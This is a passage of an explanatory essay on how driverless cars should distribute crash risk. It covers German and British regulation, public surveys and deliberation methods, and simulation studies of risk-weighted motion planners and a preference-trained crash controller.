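In the earlier street case, the last part of the rule rules out swerving into the café, because the customer is uninvolved. But the rule doesn't clearly settle whether the car should brake or hit the wall. Hitting the wall reduces expected deaths from 3.82 to 1.04, which fits the part about reducing injuries. It also sacrifices the passenger for four pedestrians, which the ban on offsetting victims seems to forbid.

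The Ethics Commission based the ban on a 2006 judgment in which the Constitutional Court held that sacrificing innocent people to save others treats them as mere instruments. But it also argued that, because nobody knows who will be in a crash when engineers write the software, programming that makes everyone safer is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms, just as compulsory vaccination can be. The commission required such programming to reduce the risk to every road user "in equal measure".

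The invented figures below show how demanding this condition is. They give yearly deaths in two equally large groups.

| Policy | Passengers | Pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Lowest total | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| More equal | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Passengers first | 1 | 11 | 12 |

None of the driverless policies helps both groups equally. A weaker condition, that everyone must be safer than with human drivers, would rule out "passengers first" and allow the other two. It wouldn't be enough to choose between them, because passengers do better under "lowest total" and pedestrians do better under "more equal".

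The commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It thought the answer might be different if several people were already in danger and the car could only affect how many of them were saved. For example, a car sliding towards five people might be able to miss three of them by turning slightly. The members admitted that they had not finished discussing such cases or fully agreed on them, and they asked for further research. This admission is useful to designers, but it does not appear in the commission's 20 rules.

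### What German law settled

The German government adopted an action plan in August 2017 to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Four years later, parliament passed an act on autonomous driving. It began as a government bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), which requires each car to have an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

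1. It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If some harm is unavoidable, it gives the protection of human life the highest priority.
3. If danger to human life is unavoidable, it does not weigh people by personal characteristics.

The Library of Congress (2021) lists the same requirements in its summary of the enacted law. In its explanation of the bill, the government cited the commission's work and the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and life. It argued that no law could cover every dilemma, so a general rule was more suitable than a list of cases.

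These requirements include only one part of rule 9, the ban on using personal characteristics. They don't mention offsetting victims or the number of injuries, and they don't give uninvolved people special protection. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, a law firm's guide, confirms that the law does not explicitly prohibit "quantitative assessments" of human life. In the street case, a manufacturer could therefore apparently program the car either to brake or to hit the wall, although a court might still object on constitutional grounds. The legislators adopted a principle that the commission had agreed on and left open the question it had not resolved.

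The ban on using age to decide whom a vehicle should spare goes against the apparent majority view, since visitors to the Moral Machine spared the younger group in about 75 percent of choices. The government defends the ban by appealing to constitutional rights, which exist partly to protect people from majorities. The ban may not be unpopular, though, because most people in Bigman and Gray's surveys chose to treat young and old equally when they had that option.

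A 2022 decree added another limit. If a car can protect its occupants only by endangering other people, it must not put the occupants' protection ahead of those people's. This rules out the ethical knob settings that favor the occupants.

The German government's bill also addressed the dispute about breaking traffic rules. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line, the car must bring itself to a safe state, suggest a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor" and send her the data she needs to approve or reject it. If she orders a manoeuvre that would endanger anyone, the car must refuse. This procedure makes an identifiable person responsible for the decision, but it doesn't establish when breaking a rule is right, and it can't help in an emergency, when there is no time to ask her.

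### Equal protection and the careful driver

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an expert group advising the European Commission doubted that anyone could regulate a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). The group thought this behaviour could count as ethical if it "emerges organically" from the way the car continuously distributes risk, provided the car aims at both safer roads and equality between categories of road users. Cars might have to treat cyclists and pedestrians differently from other traffic to protect them equally.

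This advice suits planning software, which constantly compares small risks. But safety and equality can conflict. In the table, the "lowest total" policy prevents half a death more each year than the "more equal" policy, which narrows the gap between passengers and pedestrians. The group endorsed both aims without saying how much safety to give up for equality, so an engineer could cite its report to support either policy.

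Britain has concentrated on how safe the cars should be overall. In their review of the law, the two Law Commissions proposed three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through her own fault, or safer than the average driver. According to *Automated vehicles*, the government's 2026 consultation, everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the three standards. The Law Commissions then recommended that a minister publish a standard. When an earlier government proposed "competent and careful", 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it.

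The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. In June 2026 the government proposed setting the standard at the level of a careful and competent driver, the minimum the act allows. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and that requiring one would delay cars that could save lives. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports that there are ten draft principles, that the consultation closes on 9 September, and that the act should be fully in operation in the second half of 2027.

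The government also wanted to match a new United Nations regulation on automated driving. The regulation sets the same minimum standard and would require manufacturers to support their safety claims with evidence and monitor their cars on the road. As of June 2026, the British government expected it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. A shared standard makes it cheaper to sell cars across borders. But Britons who wanted a stricter standard were then arguing against an international regulation as well as their fellow citizens.

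The requirement to make the roads safer overall can allow an unfair distribution of risk. It would not exclude "passengers first", which would reduce total deaths from 20 to 12 but kill more pedestrians than human drivers do. A regulator could still reject that policy because a careful driver would not treat pedestrians that way, but she would have to decide for herself what a careful driver owes them. The government developed most of the draft principles from five themes: vehicle control, dealing with hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions. None of these themes specifies how much risk a passenger should accept to protect a pedestrian.

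Outsiders may also struggle to find out how a car makes that trade-off. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the government decided explainability did not need its own principle. The German commission, by contrast, wanted guidance on programming to be public and reviewed by an independent body.

### Whether surveys should count at all

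The philosopher John Harris thinks that surveys such as the Moral Machine should have no influence on these rules. Savulescu and colleagues quote him calling the work "useless". He finds it "outrageous in the extreme" that mere preferences might decide who lives and who dies, and would look to moral theory instead. By contrast, Awad and colleagues had argued that ethicists' recommendations would be useless if they were too different from what ordinary people think, as Paulo and colleagues note.

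Harris is right that a majority can't make every choice permissible. Moral Machine visitors spared fit people over unfit people in 58 percent of choices, but if a car were programmed to follow that preference and killed an overweight man, the survey result would not justify his death to his family. Surveys can still show legislators that a proposed rule will meet resistance, or alert ethicists to considerations they have overlooked.

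Savulescu and colleagues add that ignoring the public would still leave human preferences in the decision, because philosophers' theories rely partly on their own intuitions about cases. Excluding everyone else's intuitions would risk replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". They also argue that in a democracy, public support is at least some reason to favour a policy.

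One proposed procedure is Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP). It adapts John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her judgements about cases and her general principles until they fit together. CREP starts from the public's judgements instead of one person's, and is meant to settle a policy without deciding which moral theory is correct.

1. Organisers collect the public's views through large surveys and, where possible, citizens' juries.
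2. They screen the results. They discard answers that depend on a passing mood or on the order or wording of the questions, and check that respondents understood the issue, had time to think and represent the population. They may also correct what people say with evidence of what people do.
3. Policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, technical experts and members of the public compare the remaining preferences with leading moral theories and accepted principles.
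4. They recommend the policy that fits best, and the normal democratic process decides whether to adopt it.

Policymakers should ignore a public preference that most reasonable ethical theories reject, however popular it is. Public opinion should have much more influence when ethicists reasonably disagree. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for cases where some theories support a widespread preference and others reject it, but they suggest that policymakers could give more weight to the theories that better capture the public's views.

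To illustrate the method, they apply three theories to three Moral Machine preferences and to a preference, reported in other research, for saving non-disabled people. One theory is contractualism, which here means choosing a rule from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance.

| Preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Verdict under CREP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | For | For | Against | Strong claim to shape policy |
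| Women over men | Against | Against | Against | Reject |
| Young over old | For | For, at least for large gaps | Against | Open; perhaps count only large gaps |
| Non-disabled over disabled | Depends on effects on well-being | Perhaps for very severe disabilities | Against | Open; needs more evidence |

Their support for saving more lives draws on a study of scarce intensive care, in which 107 of 109 participants would save five people rather than toss a coin between the five and one other person. Their caution about age comes from the same study, in which participants favoured an infant who would live much longer than another, but tended to prefer a coin toss if one would live to 40 and the other to 41.

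### Who applies the filter

CREP's results depend heavily on who does the screening and which theories they consult. Germany's commission prohibited cars from taking age into account, while Savulescu and colleagues left open whether they should. Both groups included serious moral thinkers, so a government could influence the answer by choosing whom to appoint.

How the panel divides up the theories can also change the result. Two of the three theories in the table favour saving more lives. If the panel split the Kantian view into three rights-based theories that all opposed counting lives, only two of five would favour saving more lives, even though no one had made a new argument. MacAskill and colleagues raised the same problem as an objection to following the most credible theory. A panel could reduce the problem by weighting families of theories, but someone would have to choose the weights.

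Screening for prejudice is easy when nearly everyone recognises the prejudice, as with a preference for one's own ethnic group, but harder with disability. Savulescu and colleagues note that people who regard disability as a mere difference would see a preference for saving non-disabled people as prejudice, and might remove it before the comparison with moral theories. Others would keep it and debate it. The screeners can't choose between these approaches without taking a side on the moral question. Disabled people should be among the screeners, since many report being satisfied with lives that doctors and the public tend to rate poorly.

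Correcting people's answers with evidence of their behaviour could also make the data worse, because people don't always follow rules that they sincerely endorse. For example, a pedestrian's race affects some drivers' willingness to yield. People's answers may reflect their moral views better than their behaviour does.

The preference for sparing the young arguably fails CREP's test for reliable data. Savulescu and colleagues think the Moral Machine results are fairly robust, partly because written and pictorial descriptions produced similar answers. But answers about age changed a lot when Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an option. Because the main moral theories disagree about age, CREP would give public opinion extra weight on this question, even though answers to it depend most on how researchers ask.

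The procedure can still be useful despite these problems. Organisers could have one team check the survey questions for bias before anyone sees the answers, so that screeners couldn't discard only the results they dislike. They could also publish every preference they removed, with the reason, and ask a second panel with different members to repeat the comparison. If both panels reject a preference for saving women, the verdict doesn't depend on one panel's membership. If the panels disagree about age, legislators would know that the choice is still theirs to make.

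In 2020 Edmond Awad and three other researchers proposed another way to combine principles with public opinion. In their method, researchers write short cases in which values conflict, ask the public to judge them, and use machine learning to extract general principles from the answers. These principles are easier to criticise than a list of numerical weights, because citizens can read them and object. But the researchers still decide which conflicts the public judges.

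### Reasons that everyone could accept

Public reason, an idea that Rawls made prominent, requires that the rules a state imposes rest on reasons that citizens with different moral and religious outlooks could all accept. Brändle and Schmidt apply it to driverless cars. A commentary in The Conversation on the Moral Machine's results similarly argues that citizens should justify their choices to each other. It objects that surveys don't reveal why people chose as they did, and that matching other people's views doesn't by itself justify a car's decision.

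Suppose a car has killed a woman's brother, and she asks why its software chose him. She might at least see the force of the answer that the rule gave everyone on the road, including her brother, the best chance of survival before anyone knew who would be in danger. If she were told that most respondents preferred the rule, she would have no reason she could share. That the owner paid for extra protection is a reason, but a pedestrian has no cause to accept it.

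This test would exclude a rule that favours executives over homeless people, and probably any setting that favours passengers because they are customers. It is harder to apply to the street case, because citizens with very different outlooks could accept the reasons on both sides as serious. One reason for sending the car into the café is that it gives the best overall chance of survival, but the customer's family could reply that he had taken no part in the traffic and that nobody should steer a car at him.

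So public reason can shorten the list of acceptable policies, but not always to one. A vote among the remaining policies would be fairer than a vote on all of them, because the losing side would live under a rule whose justification it could respect. However, someone would still have to judge which reasons pass the test, just as someone has to apply CREP's filter.

### What public discussions changed

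Deliberative workshops give a small group information and time to talk before the organisers record its views, whereas surveys record views that people may never have had to explain. *Public Views on Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Cass, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight workshops in Britain, attended by 48 people. The organisers looked for people likely to hold strong views, such as classic car enthusiasts, Tesla owners, and residents of off-grid homes and shared housing. Only 19 participants came from the general public. This selection helps to bring out unusual objections, but a vote among the participants would be weak evidence of British public opinion.

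The participants first discussed a future in which every car was driverless, and raised about 50 percent more concerns than benefits. They then chose several kinds of transport to compare, agreed on criteria, weighted them and scored each option. This time driverless options mostly scored well, and car enthusiasts often gave buses the highest score. In a separate experiment with a representative sample, people preferred conventional cars to driverless ones after the researchers accounted for features such as cost and travel time.

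Cass and colleagues attribute the differences to the methods, since people answer different questions differently. The change from worried discussion to favourable scores doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, because someone can name several dangers of a driverless bus and still think it the best option. Organisers would have to ask each person the same question privately before and after the discussion to find out whether it changes their views.

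Workshops for Britain's Department for Transport provide clearer evidence of how information affects opinion. In *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues studied what people thought of the "careful and competent" standard. According to the government's summary of the six workshops, participants moderately supported the standard, and accepted it more readily once they understood that it was higher than that of an average driver. This kind of agreement is good because it came from clearing up a misunderstanding rather than from pressure to compromise.

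The workshops seem to have influenced how the government described the standard more than how high it set it. Participants described good driving in terms of behaviours rather than accident statistics, and the government based its draft principles on behaviours, though most respondents to its written call for evidence had also focused on behaviours. One participant suggested using the advanced driving exam as a benchmark, and others liked the idea. Separate research by DG Cities, one of the firms behind the workshops, found that a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support for the cars. The government considered this evidence but still proposed "careful and competent" as the standard.

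The same specialists can also take part in several of these processes. Nick Reed was a member of the European expert group and a co-author of the British research on safety standards, and Reed Mobility did the work on "ethical red lines" for the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund. This overlap isn't improper, since few people have the relevant experience, but a minister who finds similar advice in all three reports should not count it as three independent opinions.

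Some researchers object to the purpose of many public dialogues. *Rejecting acceptance* criticises a model in which officials inform people about self-driving vehicles so that they will accept the technology and then adopt it. The model treats people as future users instead of citizens who might want something else. The conclusions of the UK government's *Great self-driving exploration*, based on research in Alnwick, Manchester and Taunton, partly fit this description. One part is about increasing people's knowledge of the technology and another is about ensuring its "acceptable introduction and operation".

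Open questions can reveal disagreements that such an exercise might miss. *Public anticipations of self-driving vehicles in the UK and US* analyses what 4,860 British and 1,890 American respondents wrote in their own words about whether anyone should develop the vehicles. They expressed concerns about safety more often than hopes, and many described a relationship between the technology and other road users that differs from the one developers assume.

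A ministry that wanted citizens to help decide how autonomous vehicles distribute risk could show a representative group the expected deaths under different policies, such as minimizing total risk or spreading risk more equally, and ask them to choose. It could also promise beforehand either to adopt the group's choice or to publish its reasons for rejecting it, so that participants would know how much influence they had before they took part.

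## Vehicle software: tests in simulation and the record of deployed fleets

If a citizens' panel agreed that cars should divide risk more equally, engineers would still have to decide how much more equally, and how much extra danger or delay to accept in return. Researchers have tried several ways of coding such decisions, mostly in simulation. There is much less evidence about how cars already on public roads divide risk.

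### A planner with a weight for each principle

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, which picks the cheapest trajectory, handles conflicts between moral principles by giving each one a weight. It estimates harm from how sharply a crash would change each party's speed. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a cyclist riding ahead at 5 metres per second, who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by about 4.7 metres per second and the car's by only 0.3. From each person's risk, R (harm times the probability of the collision), the planner calculates four terms:

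| Term | Calculation |
|---|---|
| T, total risk | The average of everyone's R |
| E, equality | The average gap between two people's R |
| M, worst-off | The greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1 |
| D, responsibility | A fraction r of each person's R, added up, with a higher r for people who create more of the danger |

The risk cost is aT + bE + cM − aD, where a, b and c are the weights. If every candidate exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, the planner ignores comfort and lost time and minimises the risk cost alone.

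A small detail in such a formula can reverse its moral meaning. The 2022 paper prints T as an average but D as a sum. With four road users and an r of 0.5, a careless pedestrian's risk would add R/4 to the cost through T and subtract R/2 through D, so endangering her would lower the cost on these two terms. Geisslinger and colleagues intend the opposite, and their software may well divide both terms by the number of people. But their simulations couldn't have revealed such an error, because they left responsibility out. The simulated traffic didn't react to the car, so it made little sense to blame anyone else for a crash.

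### Where the disagreement returns

In the 2022 simulations, the researchers gave every principle equal weight as an example, and they hoped that a "social consensus" would supply the real values. In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) looked for these values with an online survey. Each of its nine questions offered two ways of dividing risk between two people, with the worst possible harm rated 1.0. In one question, option A gives the first person an 80 percent chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second unharmed. Option B gives the first a 70 percent chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20 percent chance of a harm of 1.0.

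A and B have the same average risk, 0.24. A has the larger gap between the two people (0.48, against 0.08 under B) but the lower worst harm (0.6, against 1.0), so someone who chooses A must put more weight on the worst harm than on equality. Her answers to the other questions narrow down her weights in the same way.

On average, the 247 respondents gave 53.5 percent of the weight to total risk, 34.7 percent to the worst-off and 11.7 percent to equality. For about 81 percent of respondents, some set of weights could reproduce all their answers, compared with about 7 percent if people had answered at random. But their weights differed widely, and they were divided on a question that set total risk against the worst harm. Most respondents were men, many were German, and many were in their twenties. Geisslinger calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus, and suggests asking people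 in future whether they could accept a given setting.

He then ran several versions of the planner through 2,000 simulated scenes. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and researchers had designed others to be hard to drive through safely. The table shows the total harm from the resulting crashes, with each injury scored on the scale from 0 to 1. The column for other vehicles is Geisslinger's total for everyone outside the car minus the harm to cyclists and pedestrians.

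| Planner | Its own car | Cyclists and pedestrians | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Average survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| No risk terms | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

The equality planner protected cyclists and pedestrians best, but total harm was 5.34 higher than under the total-risk planner. Nearly all of that increase fell on the planner's own car, so a cyclist and a passenger could both read this table correctly and still want different weights.

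With the survey weights, the planner did 1.91 less harm to cyclists and pedestrians than the selfish planner. Geisslinger describes this as shifting harm from them to the car, and harm to the car was 0.51 higher. But harm to other vehicles was 1.07 higher, so about two thirds of the added harm fell on people who weren't in the car and had no say in its settings. These differences are small in absolute terms. One crash with the worst possible injury adds 1.0, so two such crashes could account for the whole benefit to cyclists and pedestrians.

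Considering only the worst-off did more harm to cyclists and pedestrians than selfishness did, presumably because this principle leaves out probability. A vehicle following it will run a much greater chance of a milder crash to make an unlikely crash less severe.

The worst-off principle had more than a third of the weight in the survey mix, but the results were close to those for total risk alone. A likely reason is that the survey used much larger probabilities than those on the road. With probabilities such as 20 or 80 percent, a person's risk and the worst harm were of similar size. On the road, a one-in-10,000 chance of a harm of 0.5 is a risk of 0.00005, but the worst harm is still 0.5. Raising it to the power γ can shrink it, to about 0.001 if γ is 10. Whoever chooses γ therefore decides how much the respondents' concern for the worst-off counts. A designer who has to choose an exchange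 rate between moral theories faces the same problem.

The survey also left out some of the most important settings. Geisslinger chose the weight of risk against speed by experiment and tested several values for the maximum acceptable risk, without consulting the public on either. In one simulation, a car with no maximum overtook a slow scooter despite heavy oncoming traffic, but with a maximum of one in ten million it stayed behind. Across the 2,000 scenes, a maximum of one in 100,000 cut total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, about ten times the reduction from replacing the selfish planner with the survey weights. The maximum hardly changed how the harm was divided between groups. A stricter maximum of one in a million cut total harm less, to 12.73, possibly because the simulated traffic couldn't react to a car that slowed down.

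Tolksdorf and colleagues object that this planner assesses danger using only the car's own information. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may detect enough room to pass, but the other driver doesn't know it is there and might move over. In one of their merging simulations, their car took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger one when they couldn't. Their results also count against self-sacrifice as a general policy, because the altruistic setting, which counted only other people's risk, put the car in so much danger that overall risk was the highest of the three settings.

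Geisslinger and colleagues' university planned to test their software on a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023). Road tests would at least involve drivers who react, but a few test vehicles are unlikely to crash often enough to show who bears the harm.

### A controller that learned from two people

Engineers can also train a controller on people's choices instead of writing a formula for it. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) designed a component that takes over when braking can't prevent a collision. It receives 40 numbers describing the situation and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The researchers trained and tested it on 200 written scenarios. They chose the 40 numbers to suit a driving simulator, but each test was a single choice, with no simulated driving.

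The researchers relied on two kinds of human judgement and handled disagreement differently in each. Graders applied a written codebook to every scenario to decide which action was correct. Under its utilitarian rule, the correct action was the one that hit the fewest pedestrians. When the graders disagreed, the team revised the rules and the scenarios until the answers were consistent enough. This is a sensible way to remove ambiguous wording, but it can also remove cases on which people really disagree. The team kept no statistics on how often that happened.

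The controller learned from the preferences of two people at a college, neither of whom had formally studied utilitarian or Kantian ethics. They compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethical, and their pooled answers were used to train a single Bradley–Terry model, the kind that chatbot developers use. The model's scores made up 70 percent of the controller's reward during training. If the two people disagreed about a pair, their votes would cancel out.

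The trained controller chose the codebook's utilitarian action in 42.5 percent of the test scenarios. Without the human feedback, it did so in 90.3 percent. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice to minimising casualties and that the controller faithfully learned this preference.

That may be right, but the controller may also have learned badly. It never swerved left, although that was the correct action in half of the 200 scenarios and always doing it would have scored 50 percent. A bias against swerving can't fully explain this, since the controller did swerve right. A learned preference for self-sacrifice could explain the pattern if swerving right usually endangered the passenger, but so could overfitting to a small amount of data. The researchers also trained a "Kantian" version to check that training worked, but its correct answer was always to stay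 on course, which is very easy to learn. A better check would be to test how well the model predicted the same two people's choices in scenarios left out of its training.

The tests couldn't detect harm to a minority view, because they compared the controller's choices with the codebook and not with each rater's preferences. Even a controller that usually agreed with the raters could side against the same group in every dispute. Suppose 90 percent of a larger panel hold one view and 10 percent another, and the two groups agree on 70 percent of cases. A controller that always follows the majority agrees with the average panellist 97 percent of the time, but it sides against the minority in every disputed case. Developers would need to keep each person's answers separate and report which group the controller sides with in disputed cases to notice this.

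### Deciding when the car may decide

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers look for conflicts between values before the car goes on the road. Manufacturers already define a vehicle's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (such as road type, weather and speed) in which the software can drive safely. A value-aligned operational design domain adds a ranking of goals that the car may trade off, and rules for when it must hand the decision to someone else. The ranking can be partial, so designers don't have to invent a weight for every pair of goals.

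In their motorway example, the car may choose between lower emissions, a shorter journey and smoother traffic, and none of the three has priority. The driver has accepted a journey up to 20 percent longer. The car can start driving under these rules if it doesn't plan to leave the motorway in the next 60 seconds. If it becomes 85 percent confident that the journey will exceed the driver's limit, it asks her what to do. If it becomes 70 percent confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

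This is more honest than claiming a false consensus about priorities, but the car still has to choose between the goals while it drives. Rakow and colleagues suggest refining the ranking later from user feedback, and when the car reaches the driver's limit, she decides. People who live beside the motorway breathe the exhaust but have no say in the ranking or the handover, so under the handover rule only the driver's views count.

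They also suggest guaranteeing each value a share of the decisions. For example, the environment might take priority over efficiency for more than half of the distance travelled. This would protect a minority concern better than a majority vote on every decision would. But a car could satisfy the rule by favouring the environment on empty stretches, where this doesn't slow the trip, and favouring speed wherever the two conflict. The share would need to be measured over the decisions where values conflict, rather than over distance.

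A case in AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) shows the limits of handing a decision over to a person. A dog runs in front of an autonomous car on a suburban road. The car can brake and hit the dog, steer into a roadside barrier, or swerve into the opposite lane, where an oncoming autonomous car might make room. AIhub describes the last two options as risking only material damage, which seems too optimistic about a head-on crash. A passenger or fleet manager couldn't respond in the fraction of a second available. Rakow and colleagues would have the car prepare a fallback manoeuvre in case no answer arrives, so in an emergency the car would follow the designer's default.

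Their method looks more useful for slower conflicts, such as cars that pass cyclists legally but frighteningly close. Designers would simulate such encounters and discuss them with the people affected. They could then add sensors that detect the cyclist's discomfort, forbid close passes, or let the car take longer to arrive. Rakow and colleagues have not tested the method on vehicles, and they do not say how often a car may violate a value before it counts as misaligned.

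### What experts would do about the cyclist

Suryana and colleagues asked 18 experts about the car stuck behind a cyclist at double yellow lines. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry. Most were based in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain, and their fields included motion planning, ethics, law and traffic psychology. The researchers found the first experts through their own contacts, and those experts recommended others.

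The experts first explained what a car should consider when planning any manoeuvre. Suryana and colleagues sorted their reasons into 13 categories, including safety, traffic law, fairness, efficiency, comfort, emissions and local customs. The experts then watched a video of the cyclist and predicted what would happen. Several expected the human passenger to take control and overtake, which wouldn't be possible in a driverless taxi. Some also volunteered what the car should do. Several thought it should cross the lines, and only one, the expert on the legal aspects of automated vehicles, explicitly said it should stay behind the cyclist.

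Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from the interviews:

1. The car must always put safety first.
2. If strict obedience to the law gets in the way of legitimate values such as comfort or efficiency, the car should do what is practical, provided it fully maintains safety.
3. Obeying the law is the default, but limited exceptions may be justified when it conflicts with more important values.

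An engineer can't decide the case from the guidelines alone. Experts cited safety both for and against overtaking, since overtaking is risky but a queue behind a slow car can also cause accidents. Crossing into an oncoming lane almost always adds some danger, so if the car must "fully" maintain safety, the second guideline may never apply. If a small added risk is acceptable, the engineer must again choose a maximum acceptable risk.

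The experts were also speaking for other people. Some argued that a car following closely might stress a cyclist, which is plausible, but she might prefer that to having it pass. Members of the public may also be stricter about breaking rules. The British survey respondents who would let a car break a rule were thinking of preventing an injury, which is a much better reason than getting a passenger to a meeting on time.

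### What crash records leave out

Geisslinger found that the selfish and fair planners' trajectories differed only slightly in any one scene, and that the effect on harm emerged over many scenes. A bystander would therefore struggle to tell which planner a car was using. If commercial software behaves similarly, the public will have to rely on companies' descriptions of their cars and on crash records.

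A company can describe what its software considers without disclosing how it trades those considerations off. For example, Waymo lists what its Critic model evaluates, but a cyclist can't learn from that list how much extra braking a car will do to give her another half metre of space.

Crash records are better at revealing technical failures. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, examined crash reports that American regulators require and California's records of automated driving disengaging in test cars. They found that errors in perceiving and classifying objects were the main type of technical failure. In the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, the system detected Elaine Herzberg about six seconds before hitting her but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something unknown, so it never planned a reasonable way to avoid her. Uber had also disabled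 the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. Giving pedestrians a higher weight would not have helped much if the software didn't recognise one, and Uber's decision to disable the braking probably mattered more than any rule for dilemmas.

Perception errors can also distribute risk unfairly. Chen and colleagues cite research that found that pedestrian detection differed by gender or race. A planner that ignores personal characteristics, as Geisslinger's does, will still put some groups at greater risk if the vehicle's sensors detect them less reliably.

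Recalls have a similar gap. A recall notice describes a defect and its remedy, but a car that gives cyclists too little room may be working as its designers intended.

Overall safety figures can improve without a change in how a car drives. Suppose human-driven cars, each carrying only a driver, injure 60 of their own occupants and 40 other people over a given distance. Suppose also that driverless taxis crash just as often but carry nobody for 40 percent of the distance and one passenger for the rest. They would injure about 36 occupants and 40 other people, or 76 in total. The operator could truthfully report 24 percent fewer injuries, although pedestrians and cyclists would be no safer.

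Breaking the figures down by group would reveal this, but it requires a lot of driving. Chen and colleagues cite a RAND calculation that demonstrating a fleet's safety statistically could take from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles. If cyclists suffer a tenth of all injuries, a fleet must drive roughly ten times as far to measure their injury rate as precisely as the overall rate. Distance driven is also a poor measure of cyclists' exposure, since a million miles on a freeway may involve no cyclists. Operators could publish how often their cars pass cyclists and how much room they leave, which would provide useful evidence long before there were enough injuries to measure the rate reliably.

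Simulation could also help regulators. Geisslinger found scenes in which the car's position after two seconds would differ by more than 10 metres, on average, depending on which of two principles it followed. A regulator who ran every manufacturer's software through such scenes could learn a good deal about whom each car protects, even if the manufacturers kept their weights secret.
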